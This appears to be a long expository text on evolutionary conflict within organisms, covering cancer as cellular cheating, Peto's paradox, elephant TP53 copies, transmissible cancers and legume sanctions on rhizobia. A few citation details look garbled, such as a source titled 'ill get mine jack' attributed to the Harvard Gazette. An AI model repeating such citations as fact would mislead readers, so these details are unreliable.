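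Cells can evolve to destroy themselves only because their deaths protect the eggs or sperm that carry their genes. If one damaged cell in a million would go on to cause a fatal tumour, killing all million would prevent the tumour and remove only about one thirty-millionth of a human body's cells. But too much cell death is harmful. In 2002 Stuart Tyner and colleagues described mice with overactive p53 that had fewer tumours but aged early.

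A mutation in *TP53* can disable self-enforcement in the cell that needs it. About half of human cancers have such mutations. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who usually inherit one defective copy of *TP53*, often develop cancer young.

### Neighbours and the immune system

Neighbouring cells provide a defence that the mutant cell does not control. In 1975 Ginés Morata and Pedro Ripoll found that slow-growing mutant cells in fruit flies disappeared when they grew next to normal cells, although flies made entirely of such cells could survive. This process, called cell competition, can also remove potential tumours. Fly tissue in which every cell lacks the gene *scribble* overgrows, but scattered cells without *scribble* usually die when normal cells surround them.

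Neighbours can also push a mutant cell out of the tissue, a process called extrusion. Catherine Hogan and colleagues reported in 2009 that cells with an active cancer-promoting gene, *Ras*, left a sheet of cultured kidney cells if their neighbours were normal but stayed if their neighbours carried the same mutation. Extrusion therefore depends on a difference between cells, and it would fail once mutants had taken over the area.

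Cell competition does not always favour the more cooperative cell. In 2004 two research groups showed that fly cells with extra Myc, a protein that promotes growth, could kill normal neighbours. Competition removes cells that are weaker than their neighbours, and these are sometimes the healthy cells.

The immune system polices cells throughout the body. Cells display fragments of their proteins on surface molecules called MHC (major histocompatibility complex), and T cells can kill a cell that displays an abnormal fragment. A tumour cell may escape by displaying fewer MHC molecules, but this exposes it to natural killer cells, which attack cells that display too few. Tumours can also exploit the immune system, and Aktipis and colleagues note that the inflammation it causes often helps a tumour grow.

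### Mutant clones in normal skin and oesophagus

Tissues contain mutant cells despite these defences. In a study reported in 2015, Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues sequenced 74 cancer genes in each of 234 small samples of normal eyelid skin from four people. Between 18 and 32 per cent of the cells carried mutations that selection had favoured within the skin.

In 2018 Martincorena's group studied the oesophagus in nine donors aged 20 to 75. Mutant clones accumulated with age. Although the tissue was normal, 12 to 80 per cent of cells in the middle-aged and older donors had mutations in the gene *NOTCH1*, and 2 to 37 per cent had mutations in *TP53*. *NOTCH1* mutations were several times more common in this tissue than in cancers of the oesophagus, so they may help a clone to spread without making it much more likely to become cancerous.

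Some of these clones may even protect the tissue. Bartomeu Colom and colleagues gave mice a mutation-causing chemical and tracked the microscopic tumours that formed in the oesophagus. They reported in 2021 that most of the tumours disappeared because mutant clones in the neighbouring normal tissue outcompeted them.

A clone that has spread over half of the oesophagus at the expense of other cells is hardly a cheater if it still functions as oesophageal tissue. Selection among body cells is therefore much more common than cancer.

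### Do large animals get more cancer?

If every cell had the same small chance of starting a cancer, large animals should get far more of it than small ones. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, gives the chance that at least one of C cells becomes malignant as

1 − (1 − p)ᶜ,

where p is the chance for each cell. At p = one in a million, an animal with 10,000 cells has a 1 per cent risk, one with a million cells has a 63 per cent risk, and one with three million has a 95 per cent risk.

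A longer life should add much more risk, because many cancers need several mutations in the same cell. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives the approximation

K ≈ Dt⁶,

where K is a species' intrinsic cancer risk, D its body size and t its lifespan. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. With equally vulnerable cells, the formula would make the human risk 1,000 × 30⁶, or about 730 billion, times the mouse's. Since humans do not get vastly more cancer than mice, their cells must be much better protected. This is Peto's paradox.

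Many biologists came to use the name Peto's paradox for a slightly different idea, that body size and cancer are uncorrelated across species. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) was the largest test of this in mammals. The researchers used zoo records of 110,148 adults from 191 species, with post-mortem findings for 11,840 of those animals, and counted a cancer only if the pathologist thought it had contributed to the animal's death. They first modelled whether a species had any recorded cancer deaths and then, where it did, how common they were. Body mass explained only 0.78 per cent of the variation between species. The predicted risk fell from 3.82 per cent in a 1-kilogram mammal to 2.86 per cent in a 1,024-kilogram one, a decline too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

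Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, reached the opposite conclusion. They analysed tumours in 263 species: 90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians. Earlier studies had mostly converted the findings for each species into a percentage, which is unreliable when few animals have been examined. Butler and colleagues modelled the number of tumours directly with a Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, and allowed for the number of post-mortems and the species' shared ancestry. Larger species had more malignant tumours, among birds and mammals as well as among reptiles and amphibians. Leaving out 11 unusual species made no important difference.

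The increase was small. The estimated slope for birds and mammals, 0.126 on a logarithmic scale, means about 9 per cent more malignancies for each doubling of body mass. Simons reads the increase in Butler and colleagues' graphs as going from roughly 2.5 to 7 per cent of animals. That is less than a threefold rise over a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass, so it does almost nothing to resolve Peto's original puzzle.

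Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Paradoxical indeed*. They had assembled the data that Butler and colleagues used. In their earlier analysis, *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, they found more tumours in larger species when they counted benign and malignant tumours together. The increase was not statistically significant for malignant tumours alone.

Butler and colleagues also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly had fewer malignancies than other species of the same size. They take this as a sign that better defences evolved along with large bodies, and they estimate that an Asian elephant has the malignancy rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size. Compton and colleagues object that the rate of size change does not distinguish lineages that grew from lineages that shrank. Both groups agree that large animals get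 less cancer than expected from their number of cells, and they disagree mostly about what to call the paradox.

It is harder to tell whether cancer rises slightly with body size. In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with a model that treats each animal as having a tumour or not. In mammals, malignant tumours became more common with body mass, while deaths from cancer became less common. When the researchers reshuffled the numbers of post-mortems among the species 50 times, the first trend was significant in 42 runs, and the second in 45 or 30, depending on how they measured deaths. Large animals may die of cancer less often because they survive tumours better or receive better care in zoos. With fewer than 25 post-mortems per species, it is hard even to distinguish a species with a 10 per cent tumour rate from one with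 none.

Body size is more clearly linked to cancer within a species than between species. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (2026) reports that cancer mortality rises with body weight among dog breeds. This makes sense if large breeds are too recent to have evolved stronger defences, whereas large species have had much longer to do so.

### Elephants and their extra copies of *TP53*

Elephants seem to show how such a defence could evolve. They have one ordinary *TP53* gene and about 20 retrogenes, copies made when a cell turned the gene's RNA back into DNA. In *TP53 copy number expansion*, Sulak and colleagues (2016) exposed skin cells from elephants and several related animals to DNA-damaging drugs and ultraviolet light. The elephant cells generally activated the p53 response at lower doses.

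According to *How elephants beat cancer*, the same researchers found that elephant cells needed the retrogenes for their stronger apoptosis response, and that adding the retrogenes to mouse cells made those cells more sensitive to damage. This is good evidence that at least some of the retrogenes have an effect in cells, but it doesn't show that elephants accumulated them because they prevented cancer.

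Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, argues that elephants' TP53 retrogenes may have accumulated by chance. Before the first retrogene began to multiply, the protein it encoded had already shrunk from 390 amino acids to 157. Of the African elephant's 19 copies, 14 now encode at most 88 amino acids. Nunney found no compelling evidence of selection on those 88 positions, and the number of copies fits a model in which they duplicate about once in a million generations and spread at random. A truncated protein can still be active, but those who say that selection multiplied the copies now need to show that it did.

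The evidence that elephants rarely get cancer is also weaker than their reputation suggests. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* cites a study that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants, but if the true rate were 8 per cent, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty. For Asian elephants, Compton and colleagues cite estimates from 0.4 to 14.6 per cent. Butler and colleagues found the Asian elephant's rate lower than expected for its size, but not exceptionally low.

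Other large or long-lived animals seem to rely on different defences. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, attribute the bowhead whale's resistance largely to unusually good DNA maintenance. According to Dujon and colleagues, rodent species heavier than 10 kilograms repress telomerase, the enzyme that maintains chromosome ends, in their body cells. Without it, a cell can divide only a limited number of times. The case for stronger policing in large animals therefore doesn't depend on the elephant's retrogenes.

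### Cancers that outlive their hosts

An ordinary cancer dies when its host dies, if not before, and the single-cell bottleneck keeps it out of the next generation. A few cancers have escaped this shared fate by spreading to other animals as living cells. Their tumours differ genetically from their hosts because the cells descend from an animal that died long ago.

The canine transmissible venereal tumour passes between dogs during mating. Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues compared 546 of these tumours in 2019 and estimated that they all descend from one dog that lived between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. The cancer now occurs on several continents. Clams also have transmissible cancers. Michael Metzger and colleagues showed in 2015 that leukaemia-like cancers in soft-shell clams from different parts of North America's Atlantic coast belonged to a single lineage.

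The dog tumour has also replaced its mitochondria. Clare Rebbeck and colleagues reported in 2011 that some tumours had mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA) from their hosts, and suggested that it replaced DNA damaged by mutations. In 2016 Andrea Strakova and colleagues surveyed 449 tumours and found that they had acquired host mtDNA at least five times. Strakova's group reported in 2020 that one type of dog mtDNA had repeatedly entered tumours and displaced the mtDNA already there. They think a variant in its control region gives it an advantage in copying itself. If so, the cancer cells have picked up selfish mitochondria, much like the flies that Ma and O'Farrell made by mixing cytoplasm.

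Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers, which spread when the animals bite each other's faces. The first, noticed in 1996, is usually fatal and has reduced some populations by more than 80 per cent. Ågren and colleagues say it appears to spread because devils have so little MHC diversity that their immune systems do not recognize each other's cells as foreign. Low diversity cannot be the whole explanation, because Alexandre Kreiss and colleagues found in 2011 that devils reject skin grafts from each other. Hannah Siddle and colleagues reported in 2013 that the tumour cells display almost no MHC molecules, which would hide them from the immune system even in a more diverse population.

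The devils seem to be evolving resistance. Brendan Epstein and colleagues compared devils from three populations before and after the disease arrived. In 2016 they reported that two regions of the genome had changed in the same direction in all three populations within four to six generations. Some genes in those regions are linked to immunity or cancer in humans. In the same year Ruth Pye and colleagues found antibodies against the tumour in 6 of 52 wild devils, and tumours had shrunk in four of those six. The genetic changes fit selection for resistance well, but they do not show which genes protect a devil.

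These cancers support the idea that shared fate limits what a cheating cell can achieve. Once a cell lineage can leave its host, selection can keep improving it for thousands of years. The lineage won't necessarily become more harmful, though. The dog tumour seldom kills, and a dog that survives can go on mating and spreading it.

### Is "cheating" only a metaphor?

An ordinary cancer has no such history. It starts afresh in each body and leaves no descendants, so natural selection could never build a strategy for being a tumour. Publishers Weekly's *The Paradox of the Organism* (2025), a review of a book edited by Ågren and Manus Patten, mentions a contributor who treats conflict between levels of an organism as a metaphor. This contributor would regard a cancer as separate from the organism and its interests.

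Aktipis and colleagues accept part of the objection, stating that by cheating they do not mean an evolved strategy. But the advantage to a cheating cell is literal, because the cell leaves more descendants in the body than its neighbours do. According to Maley and colleagues, cancers keep developing the same features because each kind of cheating benefits the cells that do it.

The objection is right that this selection can only go so far. A mouse's t haplotype carries improvements that accumulated over more than a million years, but an ordinary tumour has only its host's lifetime to evolve. It mostly misuses abilities that selection on whole organisms had already built, such as making blood vessels grow. The body's defences against cancer do accumulate across generations, so the arms race is unequal. "Cheating" therefore describes what the cells of ordinary cancers do, but it is misleading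 if it suggests that they evolved to do it. The cells of the dog tumour may have evolved to cheat.

Treating cancer as separate from the organism doesn't remove the problem, because a tumour begins as an ordinary part of the body and there may be no clear moment at which it stops being one. For example, a clone with a *TP53* mutation in a healthy oesophagus is still part of the animal by any practical test, although one of the clone's descendants might later kill the animal.

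### Why selection for policing weakens with age

Aktipis writes that bodies suppress cheating just strongly and long enough to function until reproductive age. Evolutionary biologists explain this generally by the weakening of selection as animals age and have fewer offspring still to come. Suppose a gene prevents a cancer that would kill 10 per cent of animals at a certain age, but reduces its carriers' lifetime offspring by 1 per cent. If animals of that age still have half of their offspring to come, the gene saves 5 per cent of offspring (0.1 × 0.5) and spreads, but if they have only 5 per cent to come, it saves 0.5 per cent and disappears.

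Selection has thus only weakly favoured defences that last into old age. Policing can decline without a gene that switches it off, as mutations accumulate and the immune system weakens. Selection against the resulting cancers is weak, but it may not fall to zero when reproduction ends, because in species such as humans older adults still help their children and grandchildren to survive.

Age alone does not explain why animals get tumours. Dujon and colleagues note that in the Compton data most tumours occurred in animals that died before their species' average lifespan. Zoo animals may get tumours earlier because their diets and activity levels differ from those under which their defences evolved.

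### Suppression without a second chance

Body cells normally reproduce only within the body, so a cancer that stays there dies with its host. Transmissible cancers can spread to new hosts, but few are known. Shared fate therefore explains why cells have so little to gain from cheating in the long run, but selection among cells also acts in the short run, so policing is needed too.

The immune system has a memory, since some T cells survive for years and respond faster to an abnormal protein they have encountered before. They remember the protein rather than the cell's behaviour, much as a piRNA preserves the memory of a sequence. A tumour can therefore escape by losing the protein, even if it grows just as fast, but not by growing more slowly while keeping the protein. Killing or extruding a cell is not reciprocity, because the cell has no later chance to cooperate.

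Cells that suppress cancer pass on their genes through related cells. A T cell that kills a tumour cell, for example, protects the body's eggs or sperm. This is clearly policing, because the T cell acts against another cell. In apoptosis triggered by p53, the cell kills itself, which is self-restraint among cells, like the sterility of a *Volvox* body cell. It is closer to policing among the genes in that cell, since *TP53* acts against the effects of a mutation elsewhere in the genome.

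Defences against cancer can be worth far more to a body than the relatedness of its cells alone would suggest. Frank's model seems at first to predict very little policing among cells that are almost identical, because such close relatives waste little on competition. But the model assumes that a small amount of selfishness does a small amount of harm, and cancer breaks that assumption. Although one mutant cell among 30 trillion hardly changes the average relatedness, its descendants can kill the whole body.

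## Legumes and the bacteria that fix their nitrogen

A gene, a mitochondrion or a body cell normally leaves descendants only through its own organism. Peas, beans, clovers and other legumes depend on nitrogen-fixing bacteria, called rhizobia, that are much less tied to their host. Each seedling picks up rhizobia from the soil rather than inheriting them through the seed, and their descendants later return to the soil and may infect an unrelated plant. Shared fate is therefore weak. But a plant exchanges nutrients with the bacteria in its roots for weeks, so reciprocity has a better chance of sustaining cooperation than it does among genes or cells.

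### Into the root and back to the soil

Nitrogen gas makes up almost 80 per cent of the air, but plants cannot use it. Bacteria called rhizobia convert it into ammonia, which plants can use. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* describes how the partnership begins in peas. The roots release compounds called flavonoids, and compatible bacteria respond with signalling molecules of their own. The root then grows a small swelling, called a nodule, around the bacteria that enter it. A single bacterium can found a nodule and have many millions of descendants there within a few weeks.

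Inside the nodule, many of the bacteria turn into bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen. The plant supplies them with carbon compounds from photosynthesis and receives ammonia in return. It also controls how much oxygen enters the nodule. The bacteria need oxygen for respiration, but too much disables the enzyme that fixes nitrogen.

When the nodule ages and breaks down, the surviving bacteria escape into the soil. In soybeans, these can include bacteroids, the cells that fixed nitrogen. Pea bacteroids cannot reproduce, so in peas only bacteria that never fixed nitrogen leave descendants. A pea nodule founded by one bacterium is therefore rather like an animal's body, which also starts as a single cell, and its bacteroids are like body cells, which leave no descendants.

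### Why would bacteria feed a plant?

Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce, and one plant usually hosts several strains. Suppose a plant has 100 nodules, each with a different strain, and divides its carbon equally among them. If one strain stops fixing, the plant loses about 1 per cent of its nitrogen, and each nodule might then get 1 per cent less carbon. If that strain produces 10 per cent more offspring from the same amount of carbon, it still has about 9 per cent more offspring than before, while the other 99 strains each have about 1 per cent fewer. This is the tragedy of the commons again, with the plant as the shared resource.

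In a model by West, Kiers and colleagues (2002), published in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, appreciable nitrogen fixation evolved only when plants gave more to the nodules that fixed more, or kept those nodules alive for longer. Better plant growth was not enough to favour fixation, and neither were the extra resources that roots leak to related bacteria in the nearby soil.

Biologists discuss three ways a legume could favour better bacteria. With partner choice before infection, the plant admits good strains more readily than poor ones. With host sanctions, it admits both and later withdraws resources from nodules that provide little nitrogen. With partner fidelity feedback, a plant that receives more nitrogen grows better and automatically has more to return to the bacteria that helped it. According to Harvard Gazette's *ill get mine jack* (2010), a plant under this feedback would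 react to a poor strain much as it reacts to infertile soil.

Legumes differ in how well they choose bacterial partners before infection. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* reports that peas formed nodules as readily with a non-fixing mutant as with an otherwise identical strain that could fix nitrogen. This would be expected if the mutation stopped fixation but left the bacterium's signals unchanged. But in 2023, Angeliqua Montoya and colleagues reported strong partner choice in the wild legume *Acmispon wrangelianus* after inoculating it with 28 pairs of strains of varying quality. Those strains could differ in their signals as well as in nitrogen fixation, so the two results are compatible.

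### Soybeans under argon

A strain that fixes little nitrogen may do badly in nodules for reasons other than sanctions. If it naturally reproduces slowly, it will have fewer bacteroids and therefore fix less nitrogen, and its low numbers will look like punishment by the plant. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single strain and preventing some of the bacteria from fixing nitrogen.

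Researchers replaced the air around soybean nodules with a mixture of 80 per cent argon and 20 per cent oxygen. The mixture contained only traces of nitrogen gas, so the bacteria could fix nitrogen at only about 1 per cent of the normal rate. Control nodules had nitrogen and oxygen in their normal proportions. If plants treated all nodules alike, the bacteria under argon should have had more energy left for reproduction than those in the control nodules.

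Kiers and colleagues did this at three scales. They treated the whole root systems of some plants for about three months. They divided the roots of 12 other plants between two chambers, one with argon and one with nitrogen, for five weeks. They also enclosed single nodules for ten days, in an experiment they repeated six times.

Bacteria that could fix nitrogen reached higher numbers in the nodules at every scale. Non-fixing bacteria had about half the reproductive success of fixing bacteria, and about half as many entered the surrounding sand or water. In the divided root systems, the numbers of fixing and non-fixing bacteria on the root surface did not differ significantly. Bacteria from the fixing nodules also survived better during five months in sterile sand.

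The plants put less into the non-fixing nodules, which stayed smaller than the fixing ones in both experiments where one plant had both kinds. Within 48 hours, the non-fixing nodules became less permeable to oxygen and had less of it inside. A cut in carbon would probably have raised the oxygen inside them, because bacteria short of carbon would have used less oxygen. When oxygen was ample, the two kinds of nodules also showed no significant difference in respiration. Kiers and colleagues therefore suggested that soybeans restrict the bacteria mainly by reducing their oxygen.

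Without nitrogen gas, the bacteria might have run short of nitrogen themselves, but Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have let them quadruple in ten days. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the plant's response reduces the reproduction of bacteria that stop fixing. Halving reproduction is also a large penalty, since a strain would come out ahead only if not fixing otherwise more than doubled its reproduction.

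### Peas and the best available strain

Stopping fixation completely is an extreme test of sanctions. In *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* (2020), Oono, Muller and colleagues point out that sanctions must respond to small differences if even slightly worse strains can gain by keeping resources for themselves. In 2006, Kiers and two colleagues let soybean bacteria fix nitrogen at about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100 per cent of their potential. The bacteria's fitness rose with the amount they fixed, which suggests that soybeans impose more severe sanctions on bacteria that fix less.

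In 2021 Annet Westhoek and colleagues showed that pea plants can treat a strain very differently even when it fixes the same amount of nitrogen. They gave plants two of three strains at a time: one that fixed nitrogen well, a mutant that fixed none, and a mutant that fixed about 30 per cent as much as the first. The strains otherwise differed genetically only in the markers used to tell them apart.

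Nodules with the mediocre strain became large and healthy when the alternative was the non-fixer. When it was the good strain, the plant reduced their carbon supply before any difference in size appeared, and they became small and white. These sanctioned nodules later fixed less nitrogen and contained fewer living bacteria. Westhoek explains in the University of Oxford's *Pea plants make smart investment decisions that could help inform sustainable agriculture* (2021) that bacteria supply nitrogen only after a few days in the nodule, so the plant has to invest before it can respond to their quality.

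Westhoek and colleagues think that the plant compares a signal of one nodule's nitrogen output with a signal of its own total nitrogen supply. The plant would not need to recognize strains to do this. Suppose an extra unit of carbon brings in 1 unit of nitrogen from a good nodule and 0.3 from a mediocre one. Moving that carbon from the mediocre nodule to the good one gains 0.7 units of nitrogen, but if the only alternative is a nodule that fixes nothing, moving it there loses 0.3.

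Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, used the same strains to study what happens inside the nodules. After 28 days, sanctioned nodules with the mediocre strain had far fewer bacteroids. Their other bacteria, the only ones that can reproduce, were smaller, probably from starvation, but had not yet declined in number. In Westhoek's experiment, their number had dropped sharply by day 56. An experimenter who counted these bacteria only after four weeks could therefore wrongly conclude that sanctions don't affect their fitness.

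Another experiment measured more than 13,000 pea nodules. On plants with only one strain, nodules with a fixing strain were 21 per cent larger than those with a non-fixing strain, according to *Managing Friends and Foes*. On plants with both strains, fixing nodules were 35 per cent larger than on single-strain plants and non-fixing nodules were 20 per cent smaller, so the fixing nodules were about twice the size of the others.

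### When two strains share a nodule

A poor strain may escape some of the penalty by sharing a nodule with a good one. Underwood and colleagues cite work that found several strains in more than 20 per cent of nodules. But the strains occupy different plant cells, so the plant could in principle cut off only the cells that contain the poor strain.

Underwood and colleagues examined 21 pea nodules that contained both the good strain and the non-fixer. The two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids and reproductive bacteria of similar size. In sanctioned nodules, cells with either strain burst open at the same time. Mixed nodules had fewer bacteroids than nodules with only the good strain, but more than nodules with only the non-fixer. Peas in this experiment therefore sanctioned each nodule as a unit.

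Studies disagree about whether legumes sanction non-fixing bacteria within mixed nodules, which contain both fixing and non-fixing strains. *Managing Friends and Foes* reports that pea plants did so, but less strongly when aphids attacked them. Other studies have found signs of cell-by-cell sanctions in more legumes, including *Lotus japonicus*, but a study of soybeans found no difference in metabolism between the sectors of a mixed nodule. Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, the fixing strain seemed to occupy 31 per cent of a mixed nodule when measured with one marker gene and 75 per cent with another.

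Underwood and colleagues conclude that sharing a nodule is not a very effective strategy for a non-fixing strain, because the plant still sanctions the nodule. But the mixed nodules in their study contained significantly more reproductive bacteria of the non-fixing strain than of the fixing strain. If the plant starves both strains equally, the non-fixing strain keeps its advantage within that nodule. Whether it gains overall depends on how many nodules are mixed.

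Suppose, for illustration, that a nodule with only fixers releases 100 units of bacteria and one with only non-fixers releases 50. A mixed nodule releases 50 units of non-fixers and 25 of fixers. The two strains infect equally well, so if 20 of 100 nodules are mixed, 40 contain only fixers and 40 only non-fixers. The fixers then release 40 × 100 + 20 × 25 = 4,500 units, and the non-fixers release 40 × 50 + 20 × 50 = 3,000. With 60 mixed nodules, the totals are 3,500 and 4,000. The non-fixers release more bacteria than the fixers once more than half of the nodules are mixed. Sharing a nodule helps non-fixers much as mixed groups help cheating amoebae.

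### Punishment or a rule for investment?

The experiments show that bacteria that are poor at fixing nitrogen do worse because of how the plant treats them, but not why plants evolved to treat them that way. *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010) uses the economics of employment to address this question.

Weyl and colleagues define host sanctions as punishment that the plant has evolved to carry out even though it loses by doing so. Such a plant is like an employer who often sees only the results of employees' work, not their effort, and threatens dismissal to discourage shirking. The threat works best if the employer is committed to carrying it out, even when keeping the employee would be more profitable at that point. Under partner fidelity feedback, the plant is more like a firm that stops spending on an unprofitable branch. The firm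 loses nothing by withdrawing and decides without considering the effect on the branch's staff.

Weyl and colleagues found in a model that costly punishment is unlikely to evolve from scratch. The first legume to punish would bear the full loss, but its neighbours would share the benefit of better bacteria in the soil. A rule for investing in productive organs avoids this problem because the plant gains at once. Plants already abandon shoots, flowers and roots that are damaged or short of resources.

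Showing that cheaters suffer doesn't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict it. In a *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011), Weyl and colleagues argue that if plants follow an investment rule, they should also shut down nodules when the soil has plenty of readily available nitrogen, even though the bacteria are still fixing nitrogen.

Some later evidence fits this prediction. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, found that nodules lost much of their oxygen-carrying red pigment when they held a mutant that could not fix nitrogen, normal bacteria under argon, or normal bacteria on heavily fertilized plants. *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* reports that heavily fertilized *Lotus japonicus* plants form miniature nodules whether or not the strain inside can fix nitrogen.

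Kiers and colleagues noted in 2003 that soybean nodules become more permeable to oxygen when the soil has less nitrogen, but less permeable when their own bacteria stop fixing it. They took this as a sign that the plant responds specifically to defection, which would suggest punishment. The contrast does show that the plant responds to the individual nodule and not just to its general shortage of nitrogen. But a plant that invests wherever the return is highest would also support working nodules more when nitrogen is scarce and abandon useless ones.

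Chen and colleagues also found that non-fixing nodules activated many of the plant's defences against microbes. The plant may be attacking cheaters. But legumes normally suppress these defences while a nodule develops, so the defences may instead activate because the plant has stopped maintaining the nodule.

In 2011, Kiers and three colleagues objected that the contract theory's model was unrealistic and that biologists had never used "sanctions" to mean costly punishment that evolved to discipline bacteria. In their view, the plant distributes resources efficiently among partners of different quality, and the effect on the bacteria is incidental. They also pointed out that a plant has many symbionts at once, so feedback through the whole plant would reward good and bad symbionts alike.

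Weyl and colleagues largely agreed. They replied that a plant is made of modules, such as separate roots and nodules, and can respond to each one. They said they had used "partner fidelity feedback" to mean this response, so part of the dispute is about terminology. West's models rule out feedback that reaches all nodules equally, but they do not depend on why a plant gives more to the better nodules.

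The experiments on peas count against costly punishment. A plant that punished poor strains would, at least sometimes, cut off a mediocre strain even when it had no better one. Peas instead support the mediocre strain until a better one is available. No experiment described here shows a legume giving up useful nitrogen to harm bacteria. The simpler explanation is an investment rule, under which the plant supports the best strain available, though natural selection may since have refined this rule in ways that make sanctions more effective.

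### Why poor strains persist

Effective sanctions should make poor strains rare, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis* describes ineffective rhizobia as ubiquitous. Westhoek and colleagues say strains that fix no nitrogen are rare in the field, while mediocre ones are common. Both descriptions can be true if non-fixing strains occur almost everywhere in small numbers. Conditional sanctions would help explain why mediocre strains are more common than non-fixing ones, since a mediocre strain does well on any plant that lacks a better one.

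A strain can also succeed by getting into roots more often. *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains* reports that non-fixing strains that compete well for nodules often gain an advantage over fixing ones. A strain that founded three times as many nodules as a rival would still produce more bacteria overall if the plant halved the number produced in each nodule. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that mixed nodules are common in wild lupines, and that some bacteria might chemically manipulate the plant into supporting them regardless of what they provide.

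A poor partner is not necessarily a cheater. *Cheaters must prosper* argues that a partner should count as a cheater only if it gains a fitness advantage over its more cooperative competitors. A strain that fixes little nitrogen because of a harmful mutation, and also reproduces poorly, does not threaten the partnership. Finding ineffective bacteria in a field therefore does not show that sanctions have failed there.

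### Decades of fertilizer

Legumes need their bacteria less when they are given nitrogen fertilizer. If a fertilized plant shrinks all its nodules, as *Lotus* does, a strain that fixes nitrogen loses the extra support that would make up for the resources it uses in fixing. Fertilizer can therefore weaken sanctions, but in the 2006 soybean experiment, adding nitrate made them more severe. The difference could come from the species or from the amount of fertilizer.

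Field evidence suggests that rhizobia become less beneficial to their hosts under long-term nitrogen fertilization. In 2015 Dylan Weese and colleagues compared rhizobia from plots in Michigan that had received nitrogen fertilizer for 22 years with rhizobia from unfertilized plots nearby. In a greenhouse, clovers grown with bacteria from the fertilized plots produced 17 to 30 per cent less biomass and contained less chlorophyll than clovers grown with bacteria from the unfertilized plots.

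The greenhouse plants grew under the same conditions, so the difference must lie in the bacteria. In 2016 Christie Klinger and colleagues compared the genomes of strains from the fertilized and unfertilized plots. They found differences in an important group of symbiosis genes, with signs of recent selection in the fertilized plots, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

It is less clear that weaker sanctions caused it. Fertilizer also changes which plants grow in a plot, and often reduces the number of legumes. The bacteria there may so spend more generations living freely in the soil, where the ability to fix nitrogen doesn't help them.

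### Can one side reciprocate alone?

Rhizobia can reproduce without a plant, so shared fate cannot explain why they fix nitrogen. Each nodule trades nitrogen for the plant's carbon day after day, and the plant responds to what each nodule has provided. The chance that the exchange will continue the next day is far above the thresholds for reciprocity in the repeated game.

However, there is little sign that the bacteria reciprocate. A bacterium with a mutation that stops fixation cannot start fixing when the plant reduces its carbon or oxygen. Sanctioned nodules do fix less nitrogen afterwards, but this need not be retaliation, since fixation takes a lot of energy and would fall in any nodule that ran short of it. For the plant's response to work as reciprocity, the nodule would have to fix more nitrogen after a sanction and regain the plant's support. By the fifth week, many of the plant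 cells in a sanctioned pea nodule have lost their shape or burst, so there is little left to restore.

*Negotiation, Sanctions, and Context Dependency in the Legume-Rhizobium Mutualism* models the exchange as a negotiation between the plant and its nodules, in which both sides can adjust. That would be closer to reciprocity, but the experiments with mutants and argon cannot test it, because bacteria that are unable to fix nitrogen cannot respond to the plant by supplying more.

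The bacteria change mainly over generations. Rebecca Batstone and colleagues grew rhizobia with five lines of barrel medick, a small relative of clover, for about a year. The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) reports that the more beneficial of the starting strains quickly became more common with all five lines, even those that discriminated least between strains. Some bacteria also acquired mutations that suited them to their own host line. The population became more helpful because helpful bacteria left more descendants, so no bacterium needed to learn from how a plant treated it.

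When only the plant adjusts what it gives to what it receives, its behaviour is best described as partner choice after the partnership has begun. The plant gains by moving resources to its better nodules, and it would gain just as much if the bacteria it abandoned never changed. Ågren and colleagues count a response as strict enforcement only if it evolved at least partly to reduce selfishness. If the legume's response is an older rule for investing in productive roots, its effect on selfish bacteria began as a by-product. Reciprocity would require a partner that supplies more when the plant gives more, as some biologists have claimed for the fungi that trade minerals with plant roots.

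## Plants and mycorrhizal fungi

Most land plants feed carbon to fungi that live partly inside their roots. The fungi grow through the soil as fine threads, called hyphae, and supply the roots with phosphorus and other nutrients. Biologists call the combination of root and fungus a mycorrhiza. As with legumes and their bacteria, neither partner inherits the other. But plants and mycorrhizal fungi usually each have several partners at once, so a fungus that gets little carbon from one root may be able to send its phosphorus to another. If plants and fungi each adjust what they give to what they receive, they have the two-sided reciprocity that genes, cells and rhizobia seem to lack.

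### Carbon for phosphorus

Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, the most widespread kind, live with about 70 per cent of land plant species. Their hyphae enter the cells of the root and branch into tiny tree-like structures called arbuscules, where much of the exchange takes place. The plant supplies sugars and fats in return for mainly phosphorus. Roots take up phosphorus faster than the soil nearby can replace it, so the plant benefits from hyphae that reach past the depleted zone.

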